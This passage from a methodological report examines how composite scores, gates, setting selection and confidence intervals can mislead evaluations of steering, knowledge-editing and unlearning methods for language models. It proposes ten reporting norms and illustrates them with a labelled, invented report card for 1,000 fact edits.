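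| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.72 | **0.71** | rejected |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.50 | **0.74** | 0.66 | rejected |

(Own illustration.)

The three formulas produce different winners, which keep 50%, 64% and 82% of everything else. Raising the gate to 0.85 would make strength 2 the winner, so the result depends largely on where the gate is set.

If the preservation test has two answer options, a score of 0.50 is chance level, so the model selected by arithmetic mean does no better on it than guessing. When preservation is rescaled so that guessing scores 0, the strength with the highest arithmetic mean changes from 5 to 2, and the strength with the highest harmonic mean changes from 4 to 3 (own calculation). The rescaling has to happen before the search, because rescaling afterwards can only show that a poor setting was selected.

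For each unlearning method, Chen and colleagues selected the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) with the highest arithmetic mean of forgetting and utility. The unmodified model scores 0.554 by that rule. For three of the ten methods, even the best checkpoint scored lower (own calculation). If the researchers had included a learning rate too small to change the model, they would have selected the unchanged model for all three.

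*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) selects settings by the average score on the retain set minus the average score on the forget set. This ranks settings exactly as the arithmetic mean of retention and forgetting does, because forgetting is 1 minus the forget-set score. Settings that do nothing are also common. In one of the paper's sweeps, three of four learning rates left accuracy on the forget set essentially unchanged.

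### One strength per concept, per method or for everything

*Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents FLAS, the method that moves activations step by step towards a concept, and tests it at one fixed strength for all concepts. *AXBENCH* and most earlier papers instead choose the best strength for each concept, which Jin and colleagues say "can mask sensitivity" to that setting. A method might work only within a narrow range of strengths that differs between concepts, and its score won't show this if a search finds the range every time.

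Tuning for each concept is also noisy. When Jin and colleagues tuned an older method this way, they chose among 11 strengths using five prompts per concept. For a single concept, FLAS's scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of about 0.43. An average over five such scores has a standard error of 0.19 on a scale of 0 to 2 (own calculation), so a strength will often score highest by chance.

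But a fixed strength isn't automatically fair, because the same number can have different effects in different methods. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) tries strengths from 0.4 to 60 for one method and from 10 to 800 for another because their vectors differ in scale. A badly chosen fixed strength can also make a usable method look useless. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) found severe trade-offs in a commercial steering tool, but lists testing only one strength as a limitation, since a weaker setting might have done less damage.

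A third option is to tune one strength for the whole method. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) does this for a model that reviews scientific papers, using 100 paper–review pairs kept apart from the final test. It first compares groups of layers at strength 0.10, then tries eight strengths at the best layer and chooses 0.15. This takes much less compute than trying every combination, but it can miss a layer that works best at another strength.

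I think the choice between the tuned score and the fixed score depends on who will use the method. A developer who can tune each concept before release should look at the tuned score, while the fixed score suits a service that lets users type in any concept. A full sweep of settings gives both scores, and the gap between them shows how much the method depends on tuning.

Whichever option researchers choose, all the published measures should come from the same setting. For each of ten concepts, *Retrieval is Enough* picks the strength with the best overall score and, separately, the strength with the best concept score. The HARP method scores 0.20 out of 2 overall and 0.78 for the concept. The paper explains that strengths high enough to produce the concept start to damage the text. These scores can come from different strengths, so there may be no single setting that achieves both.

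Some papers select settings using thresholds rather than an average. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) suggests first finding the largest strength at which the model doesn't clearly break down (for instance, by giving the same output for every prompt). Up to that strength, the developer maximizes how strongly the concept appears while keeping the loss of text quality below a stated limit. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) used thresholds to choose settings for older unlearning methods. Among models that kept enough of their other knowledge, it gave priority to those with less than 4% of the knowledge to be removed still left, even if others kept slightly more of their other knowledge.

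### Selecting and reporting on the same data

The best of many measured scores is usually a little too high because of chance. Suppose 27 settings are equally good, and chance alone makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best-scoring setting will appear about 0.020 better than it is, while the best of only three settings will appear 0.008 better (own calculation). Searching more settings therefore inflates a method's best score more.

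Chen and colleagues tried between 3 and 27 settings per method and chose among them using the same test questions they report results on. They warn that the resulting scores "may be optimistic" and that readers shouldn't give much weight to small differences. They didn't use the robustness tests to choose settings, so that part of the score isn't inflated in the same way.

Cross-validation removes this bonus without requiring more data. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) tests steering on 16 sentence openings, divided into five groups. The researchers choose the best of 14 strengths on four groups, score it on the fifth, and repeat this until each group has been held out once, so no opening helps to choose the strength at which it is scored. Xenos and colleagues use three groups for their personality tests, and their range of strengths starts at zero, so the search includes the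 unmodified model.

Cross-validation doesn't fix a flawed scoring formula, though. If the score rewards damage, the search will select a damaged model, and that model will also score highly on fresh data.

### Trade-off curves and dominance

The ranking of methods can change depending on which setting is chosen for each one, so *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) reports results for every setting. The settings range from those that barely change the model to those that reach the target level of forgetting. Plotting efficacy against preservation across these settings gives a trade-off curve for each method.

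One result dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. If setting A scores 0.70 for efficacy and 0.90 for preservation, and setting B scores 0.65 and 0.90, A dominates B, and every sensible composite will rank A higher. If B instead scored 0.95 for preservation, neither would dominate. The Pareto frontier is the set of results that no other result dominates.

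Being on the frontier is a weak reason to choose a model, because an unchanged model and a wrecked one can both be there. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) lists four undominated results for one of its tasks. Lower is better in both columns.

| Method | Leakage of the deleted information | Perplexity on retained text |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 99.9% | 1.24 |
| SELU | 92.9% | 1.29 |
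| GraphSU (the paper's own method) | 46.8% | 3.27 |
| GRU | 38.1% | 79.11 |

DPO removed almost nothing, and GRU badly damaged the model, but neither is dominated. The paper therefore sets a limit of 10 on perplexity and checks whether the choice of limit matters. GraphSU leaks least under every limit from 5 to 50, but SELU would leak least with a limit of 3, and GRU would with a limit of 80.

Dominance is more useful for rejecting methods than for choosing one. It also supports claims that don't depend on how a composite score is weighted, such as Yang and colleagues' finding that no steering method dominated a tailored prompt.

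Some authors summarize the whole curve by the area under it. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports an area of 0.559 for its method, 34% more than the baseline's. This area is another composite score, and it gives weight to parts of the curve that nobody would use. Two curves with the same area can also suit different purposes.

### Comparing methods at equal preservation

A fairer comparison brings every method to the same preservation and then looks only at efficacy. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) does this by mixing the weights of the models before and after unlearning:

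mixed weights = (1 − α) × original weights + α × unlearned weights

The mixed model is the unmodified model at α = 0 and the fully unlearned one at α = 1. The tester looks for the largest α at which the model keeps a stated share of its original score on the retained data. The paper uses mixing rather than changing the training settings because mixing changes the model smoothly and doesn't require another unlearning run.

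The next table shows results for Llama-2-7B after unlearning 10% of the fictitious authors in the TOFU dataset. All columns give extraction strength, a measure of recall that should stay high for retained answers and fall for forgotten ones.

| Method | Retained | Forgotten | Retained, reworded | Forgotten, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.828 | 0.831 | 0.530 | 0.310 |
| GradDiff | 0.777 | 0.098 | 0.478 | 0.120 |
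| KL | 0.777 | 0.279 | 0.473 | 0.124 |
| NPO | 0.777 | 0.370 | 0.510 | 0.124 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.702 | 0.492 | 0.483 | 0.242 |
| RMU | 0.787 | 0.753 | 0.487 | 0.320 |

GradDiff, KL and NPO have almost identical retention, so their scores in the second column can be compared directly, and GradDiff's is clearly the best. On reworded answers, however, all three have forgotten roughly the same amount, and NPO has retained more. GradDiff's advantage seems to come mostly from suppressing the exact wording. RMU could recover its retention only by moving so close to the original model that it hardly forgot anything.

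The matching is inexact because gradient ascent kept 85% of the original retention and RMU kept 95% (own calculation), which makes those two rows harder to compare. The method also always ranks lower recall as better, so it can favour models that recall less than a model never trained on the material to be forgotten. The results describe the mixed models, which a developer would have to use in place of the original unlearned ones.

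Matching methods on something other than utility can mislead. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compares two methods that delete the same number of weights, and the one that causes more forgetting also loses more utility. To separate the two effects, the paper varies each method's strength and compares only models within the same band of utility. It prints a dash where a method has no model in a band, which is better than extrapolating a value.

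Developers can also compare methods at equal efficacy. A developer who needs 90% of edits to succeed can choose the mildest setting of each method that reaches 90%, then compare preservation at those settings. It makes sense to match methods on whichever measure has a firm requirement.

### When the curves cross

Comparing methods at only one level of retention may favour one of them by accident, so *GRU* (2025) compares unlearning methods at 85%, 90% and 95% of the original retention. A single ranking is reasonable if the order is the same at all three levels, but the order changes in the following example.

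| Preservation | Efficacy of method A | Efficacy of method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.74 |

(Own illustration.)

A's best harmonic mean is 0.82 and B's is 0.77, so a leaderboard would put A first. But B is the better choice for anyone who needs to keep at least 90% of the model's other knowledge. The curves cross at a preservation level between 0.85 and 0.90, with A better below the crossing and B better above it. If an application needs a single winner, its developers should fix the required preservation level before they see the results.

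### How many models to train

Researchers often repeat an unlearning run several times from the same trained model. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, tested whether this is enough. They trained image classifiers with 75 training seeds (numbers that set a program's random choices) and ran each unlearning method with 10 unlearning seeds per trained model. They repeated this for five image categories to be forgotten in each of three setups.

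If there are I trained models and J unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average result is

(1 / I) × (training variance + unlearning variance / J)

More unlearning runs shrink only the second term. With one trained model, the training variance remains in full, however many runs follow.

| Method | Training variance | Unlearning variance | Typical error, 1 model × 10 runs | Typical error, 10 models × 1 run |
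|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Teacher | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| UNSIR | 38.6 | 22.9 | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| SSD, corrected version | 455 | 0 | 21 | 6.7 |

(Accuracy on the forgotten category, for forgetting whole categories. Errors are standard deviations in percentage points, calculated here from the published average variances.)

The corrected version of SSD is deterministic, so repeating it on one model gives the same answer every time and doesn't show how greatly its results differ from one trained model to another. Those differences may be exaggerated, because Lanyon and colleagues fixed an error in the original code without retuning the method.

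Estimating UNSIR's forgetting with a 95% confidence interval two points wide would require an estimated 184 trained models on average, with three runs on each. That number varied widely between categories, and another method, Random Labels, needed only one trained model. When the task was to forget a subcategory, however, Random Labels' results varied much more between unlearning runs than between trained models.

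Their test on language models was small. It used five training seeds, with one unlearning run for each, and the task was to forget 1% of TOFU's invented authors. With some methods, including gradient ascent, individual results ranged across nearly the full scale of both utility and forget quality. Training each model on the invented authors took about ten minutes, so there is little reason to use only one training seed at this size.

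### Confidence intervals for a composite score

The test questions are a sample, and a different sample would give a different score. The bootstrap estimates how much the score would vary between samples. An evaluator draws 1,000 edits at random from a test of 1,000, allowing repeats, and recomputes the composite. After several thousand repetitions, the range spanned by the middle 95% of the results is a 95% confidence interval.

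Each draw must take a whole case, which is the edit with its paraphrases and neighbouring facts. Results within a case tend to rise and fall together, so drawing single questions would make the interval too narrow. Questions from a general benchmark such as MMLU need a separate draw in each repetition. Any gate, rescaling or averaging must also be reapplied in each repetition. The share of repetitions in which a method passes the gate then shows how secure its pass is. This share would have been useful for entries near the SemEval threshold.

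Jin and colleagues resampled concepts in this way. FLAS scored 1.015 on 100 new concepts with Gemma-2-2B, with an interval from 0.968 to 1.060 and a standard error of 0.024. Treating all 1,000 replies as independent would have given a standard error of 0.016 (own calculation), about a third too small.

On that model, FLAS led prompting by 0.253, far more than sampling could explain. On Gemma-2-9B, it led by 0.022 (1.113 against 1.091). The paper gives no interval for the larger model, but if the uncertainty is similar, that lead is smaller than the standard error of FLAS's score alone. Choosing a different 100 concepts on the smaller model moved the score between 0.994 and 1.023, a wider range than the lead on Gemma-2-9B. The prompting score also comes from earlier work that used a different set of new concepts. On this evidence, the two methods are tied on new concepts with the larger model.

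When two methods run on the same cases, the interval should be for the difference between their scores. Each repetition draws one set of cases, scores both methods on it and subtracts one score from the other. Difficult cases lower both scores, so much of the noise cancels. For example, removing one component of FLAS lowered its score from 1.015 to 0.969. The separate intervals overlap heavily, and the difference is 1.4 standard errors if the two samples are treated as unrelated (own calculation). The paired comparison gives 2.2, which passes the usual 5% threshold. Two methods can therefore differ significantly even when their separate intervals overlap. If the interval for the difference includes zero, the data don't establish which method is better, and the two should share a rank.

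The lowest-scoring measure usually contributes most of the uncertainty in a harmonic mean. For example, if efficacy is 0.60 and preservation is 0.90, each a pass rate over 100 cases, their harmonic mean is 0.72, give or take 0.07. If the errors are independent, efficacy contributes 93% of the variance (own calculation). Adding efficacy cases would therefore narrow the interval much more than adding preservation cases.

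A bootstrap over cases captures only the uncertainty from the choice of cases. It leaves out the variation between trained models that Lanyon and colleagues measured, and including that requires training more models. It also leaves out the luck in picking the best of 27 settings. To include that, each bootstrap repetition has to rerun the selection, with separate cases for choosing and scoring.

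## What to report: proposed norms and a completed example

Standards for reporting AI evaluations already cover some of what should accompany a composite score, such as confidence intervals and separate results for each component. The standards described here don't cover what an unchanged or a wrecked model would score, or whether the intended change and the preservation happened in the same cases. The norms in this section are meant to fill that gap.

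### What existing standards ask for

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a voluntary draft guide that the US standards agency released for comment in January 2026. The guide covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. In a response, *NIST benchmark reliability*, Princeton researchers argued that accuracy is not enough as an objective and that the guide should also cover reliability. In a separate statistical report, AI 800-3, NIST analysed 22 leading models on three benchmarks and found that generalized linear mixed models, a family of statistical methods, often measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

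The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, published a similar guide in July 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends that evaluators measure the sub-components of an ability separately, consider a human or AI baseline, and record every change they make while tuning a test, with the reason and the effect. It also recommends checking automatic scoring against human judgement on a representative sample. The guide does not cover the interpretation of results, the stage at which composite scores do most of their harm.

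Narrower standards ask for more detail on specific points. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which covers tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state which results would show that a model has or lacks the ability. It also asks for results under alternative test conditions and for any notable disagreement about what the results mean. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a standard for software engineering, requires a confidence interval for every main measure and a figure for how much results vary between runs. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which covers scores from judge models, asks for the full distribution of scores, the share that passes at a range of thresholds, and a comparison with simple controls to show whether something trivial could produce the same agreement.

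Poor compliance is a bigger problem than a shortage of standards. *EvalCards* (2025) had already reviewed the literature on poor reporting and proposed a common format. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) then coded 730 recommendations from 52 papers and checked about 100,000 published results against a schema based on them. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result. The typical benchmark documented about a tenth of what the schema covers. Reuel and colleagues partly blame long checklists, which take a lot of effort and duplicate work. They therefore designed their format to be useful even when only partly filled in. This is a good reason to keep the list of required items short for small papers.

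### Ten norms

The norms in the table are this report's proposal, not an agreed standard. The second column lists the minimum for a small paper, and the third lists the full set for a benchmark or a decision to deploy a model.

| Norm | Small paper | Benchmark or deployment decision | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Every component beside the composite | Yes | Yes | A wider table |
| 2. Reference rows | Unmodified model, plus a wrecked model calculated from chance levels | Unmodified, wrecked, random intervention and best available ideal, all tested | Extra runs, and sometimes extra training |
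| 3. Exact formula | Yes | Yes | A few lines of text |
| 4. Gates set in advance, corrected for chance | Only if a gate decides anything | Yes | Somebody has to defend a number |
| 5. Joint success | Yes, if the tests belong to single cases | Yes, under two survival rules | Related questions for every case |
| 6. Worst-preserved group | Yes | Yes, with a minimum group size | More questions per group |
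| 7. Behaviour before and after | Optional | Yes, on full replies | A judge model and some human checking |
| 8. Several strengths | Optional | Yes | More runs |
| 9. Ranking under a second formula | Optional | Yes | Almost nothing |
| 10. Separate selection data, and intervals | Yes, over cases | Yes, also over several trained models | Fewer cases left for testing; more training |

**Components and formula.** If the table includes every component, readers can see which measure produced the composite and can recompute it. Recomputing also catches mistakes, such as the apparent copying error in the OpenUnlearning ranking. It requires the whole formula, including the weights, any rescaling, the order of averaging, and how zeros and negative values are handled.

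Papers should also report the scoring rule for each component, because the rule can change how methods rank. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, compared four editing methods on CounterFact. On GPT-J, MEMIT came first with 0.866 when the new answer only had to be more likely than the old one, but last with 0.312 when the score was the share of answer tokens that were the model's top prediction.

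**Reference rows.** Pohl and colleagues also ran an unedited model on RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests both the consequences of an edit and facts the edit should leave unchanged. Scored on generated text, unedited GPT-J got 0.543 and the best of the four editors got 0.537. Unedited GPT-2 XL also scored higher than the best editor, 0.562 to 0.542. Without the unedited model's row, the best editor would have looked like a success in both cases.

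For a small paper, one can calculate the wrecked model's row from chance levels. A benchmark should include a real wrecked model, made for instance by running a method at many times its usual strength, because damaged models don't always score exactly at chance. The random intervention shows how much effect any disturbance of the same size would have. For steering, it is a vector built from shuffled labels. For editing, it can be a random change of equal size to the same weights. For unlearning, it can be the same method run on texts the model never saw.

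The best available ideal also depends on the intervention. For steering, it is a well-written prompt. For editing, it is the unmodified model with the new fact stated in the prompt. For unlearning, it is a model never trained on the data to be forgotten, or a substitute for that model. *Position* recommends judging utility, as well as forgetting, against this model.

Under that recommendation, a preserved skill can be a sign that unlearning was incomplete. Suppose a company trained a model on mathematical solutions it had no right to use, and the model became better at mathematics in general. A model never trained on those solutions would lack that improvement. If the model still has it after unlearning, the data still influences the model, even though the surviving skill would count as a success in an ordinary utility score. *Position* therefore proposes using new problems to test separately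 for skills that the deleted data probably taught.

**Gates.** A minimum score means little unless it is measured as ability above chance. In the SemEval contest, a model could pass the gate after losing half its above-chance score on MMLU. Authors should set the gate before they see any results, because afterwards they can easily choose one that their preferred method passes. They should also state what use the gate is meant for, since losing 5% of general knowledge may be acceptable in a tool that drafts emails but not in one that answers medical questions.

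**Joint success and the worst group.** Other fields already publish something like joint success. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) grades answers to 615 questions, each against several criteria. Its standard score is the average share of criteria met, but it also reports a "Complete Answer" score, which counts a question only if the answer meets every criterion.

In editing, a case is an edit with its related questions. In steering, a case is a single reply, and joint success is the share of replies that express the concept and still answer the instruction fluently. In unlearning, evaluators have to construct each case, for example by pairing a forgotten author with a few similar authors from the retain set.

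The worst-preserved group matters because damage is usually uneven, and an average over many unaffected questions hides it. But the lowest of many scores is partly due to chance. If 20 groups of 50 questions all have a true preservation rate of 0.90, the lowest will typically score about 0.82 (own calculation). A few large groups, named in advance, are therefore better than many small ones.

**Behaviour before and after.** Preservation means that the model still behaves as it did before, so its own earlier answers are the natural standard. *SUIT* (2025), an editing-method paper, shows two easy ways to apply this. On CounterFact, it tests only facts that the model gave correctly before the edit. On ZsRE, the model almost never gave the listed answer, so the paper uses the model's earlier reply as the reference and checks whether the first one to four tokens are the same after the edit.

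Testing only known facts leaves out shaky knowledge, which may be lost first. Exact matching counts harmless rewording as damage. Comparing the meaning of full replies avoids this, but it needs a judge, and people have to check a sample of the judge's decisions.

**Strengths and a second formula.** Results at several strengths show whether a method works over a wide range or only at the published setting. Ranking the same results under a second formula shows whether the order depends on the formula. The second formula should be of a different kind, such as the minimum if the first is a harmonic mean, because similar averages tend to agree. If the two rankings differ, authors should say so where they present the ranking.

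**Selection data and intervals.** Yang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing each method's strength on the full evaluation set may make their results somewhat optimistic. Setting aside a fifth of the cases for tuning avoids this but makes the estimates slightly less precise.

*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2025) argues that a summary score over several tasks should also account for uncertainty, so the composite needs an interval as much as its parts do. Yang and colleagues calculate the interval for their composite by resampling concepts, and state what it leaves out, including variation between training seeds.

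### A report card for 1,000 edits

In this invented example, a developer changes 1,000 facts in a model, such as Watts Humphrey's employer, and wants to know whether to release the result. The developer writes down the rules before testing:

- **Efficacy** is the share of edits for which the model gives the new answer in free text. It is rescaled so that the unmodified model scores 0, and negative values count as 0.
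- **Preservation** uses ten questions per edit, all of which the unmodified model answers consistently. Two concern other facts about the same subject, such as Humphrey's birthplace. Three concern neighbours, such as other people with the same employer, and five are unrelated. An answer survives if it means the same as before. Questions whose answers the edit ought to change, such as the city where Humphrey works, are left out.
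- **The composite** is the harmonic mean of efficacy and the share of all 10,000 answers that survive, both averaged over cases first.
- **Joint success** requires the new answer, both other facts about the subject, and at least two of the three neighbouring facts.
- **The gates** are 0.70 for efficacy and 0.80 for each group of questions and for general knowledge above chance. The lower end of the 95% interval has to clear them.
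- **The strength** is the one with the best composite on 200 other edits.

General knowledge comes from a separate test of 4,000 questions with four answer options. The counts are as follows.

| | New answer given (of 1,000) | Same subject kept (of 2,000) | Neighbours kept (of 3,000) | Unrelated kept (of 5,000) | General knowledge (of 4,000) | Joint success (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
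| Unmodified model | 20 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 2,600 | 20 |
| Wrecked model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Random change of equal size | 20 | 1,960 | 2,940 | 4,930 | 2,590 | 19 |
| New fact in the prompt | 970 | 1,860 | 2,970 | 5,000 | 2,600 | 845 |
| Edit, half strength | 780 | 1,640 | 2,880 | 4,980 | 2,560 | 505 |
| **Edit, chosen strength** | **940** | **900** | **2,670** | **4,930** | **2,480** | **248** |
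| Edit, double strength | 985 | 400 | 2,100 | 4,750 | 2,120 | 90 |

The scores follow from the counts. The second formula is the smaller of efficacy and the worst group's preservation.

| | Efficacy | Preservation | Composite | Worst group | General knowledge above chance | Joint success | Second formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0 |
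| New fact in the prompt | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Edit, half strength | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| **Edit, chosen strength** | **0.94** | **0.85** | **0.89** | **0.45** | **0.93** | **0.25** | **0.45** |
| Edit, double strength | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

(Own illustration. The wrecked model and the random change both have a composite of 0.)

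A paper that reported only efficacy (0.94), preservation (0.85) and the composite (0.89) would impress most readers. The 95% interval for the composite is about 0.88 to 0.90, so a larger test would give almost the same score. General knowledge also looks fine.

The damage is in the facts about the edited subjects, of which the model kept only 900 of 2,000 (0.45, with an interval from 0.42 to 0.48). The composite falls only slightly because these questions make up a fifth of the preservation test, while half of the test consists of unrelated questions whose answers rarely change. Giving the three groups equal weight would lower the composite only to 0.85.

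Joint success is 0.25, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.27. Of the 940 edits that worked, 248 left the related facts intact and 692 did not. Of the 60 that failed, 52 left those facts intact. So when the method does change Humphrey's employer, it usually changes something else about him too. Under a looser rule that allows one of the two facts about the subject to change, joint success rises to 0.52, which is still poor.

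A reader couldn't have worked this out from the published averages. The limits on joint success derived earlier require the share of cases in which the related facts survived, which is 0.30 here. The published 0.85 is instead a share of all the questions, half of which are unrelated to any edit, so entering it with 0.94 would wrongly put joint success between 0.79 and 0.85.

The developer should reject the model at this strength because it fails the gate for facts about the same subject and would fail any gate above 0.45. Stating the new fact in the prompt does better on every measure except prompt size, so the developer needs a reason to edit the weights, such as having too many facts to look up for each question.

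Half strength deserves another look because it has twice the joint success of the chosen strength, despite a lower composite, and the second formula ranks it first. It passes all the gates, but it barely passes the one for facts about the same subject, where the interval starts at 0.801. The developer noticed this setting in the test results, so it needs testing on a fresh set of edits before anyone relies on it. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* requires the same for any comparison that researchers picked after repeated looks at the data.

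### Objections

Leaderboards need a single ranking, and the norms allow one. A leaderboard can remove every entry that fails a gate, rank the rest by joint success, and show the components in the next columns. Entries whose difference could be due to chance can share a rank. Reuel and colleagues go further and link every published score to the benchmark, subset and measure it came from, so readers can trace a composite to its components.

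People will still quote the top line without the rest, so it should be a number that does little harm on its own. In the example, someone who heard only "joint success 0.25" would ask what went wrong, but someone who heard only "0.89" would see no reason to ask. Joint success is still imperfect because it depends on the survival rule and leaves out damage to the model as a whole, so it should be reported with the gates.

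Any exact threshold for a gate is partly arbitrary, and developers may tune their methods to just meet it, as Ramakrishna and colleagues suspect the SemEval teams did.

Tuning a model to just meet the threshold does no harm if the threshold reflects what users need and the test covers it. The harm in SemEval arose because the test was so narrow that a model could pass while answering "6 6 6" to a simple question. A second test that developers don't see in advance would make it harder for such a model to pass. Requiring the lower end of the interval to meet the threshold also helps, because a model tuned to score exactly at the threshold will then usually fail.

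The choice of gate value matters less if authors show which methods would pass at other values. In the example, any gate from 0.46 to 0.80 for facts about the same subject gives the same verdict on both the chosen strength and half strength. At 0.85, only the prompt passes. If a small change in the gate reverses a verdict, readers should treat that verdict as undecided.

Some of the additional measures require almost no extra work. If the questions are organized by case, testers can calculate joint success, the worst group's score, the second formula's score and the intervals over cases from answers they already have. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), which recommends a similar checklist for small models, also advises keeping the full text of every answer. Anyone can then apply a new scoring rule later without running the models again.

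Each row of the example needs 15,000 short answers, so the seven rows need 105,000, and a small paper that tests only the unmodified model and the chosen strength needs 30,000 (own calculation). This is affordable for models of the size used in most of this research. Human checks and extra training cost much more, and a never-trained reference is usually impractical for a large model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers it an open question whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice. A sensible compromise is to run the full set once for a new benchmark and let papers that use the benchmark cite the reference rows if they test the same model in the same way.

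**More measures allow selective reporting.** With ten measures, an author can put the best one in the abstract. The norms address this objection least well. Naming the main measure, the groups and the gates before testing limits the choice, but without a dated public record, few readers can check when the authors named them. A fixed table is easier to enforce because readers can see an empty cell.

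Publishing the result for every case is the best protection, because others can then calculate whatever the paper left out. Such checks are rare. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their data had results from only one party. When several organizations reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% about half the time.

Publishing every case isn't always safe, for example when an unlearning test includes questions about weapons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests giving the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and printing that body's statement in the report. The counts and scores can usually still be public.
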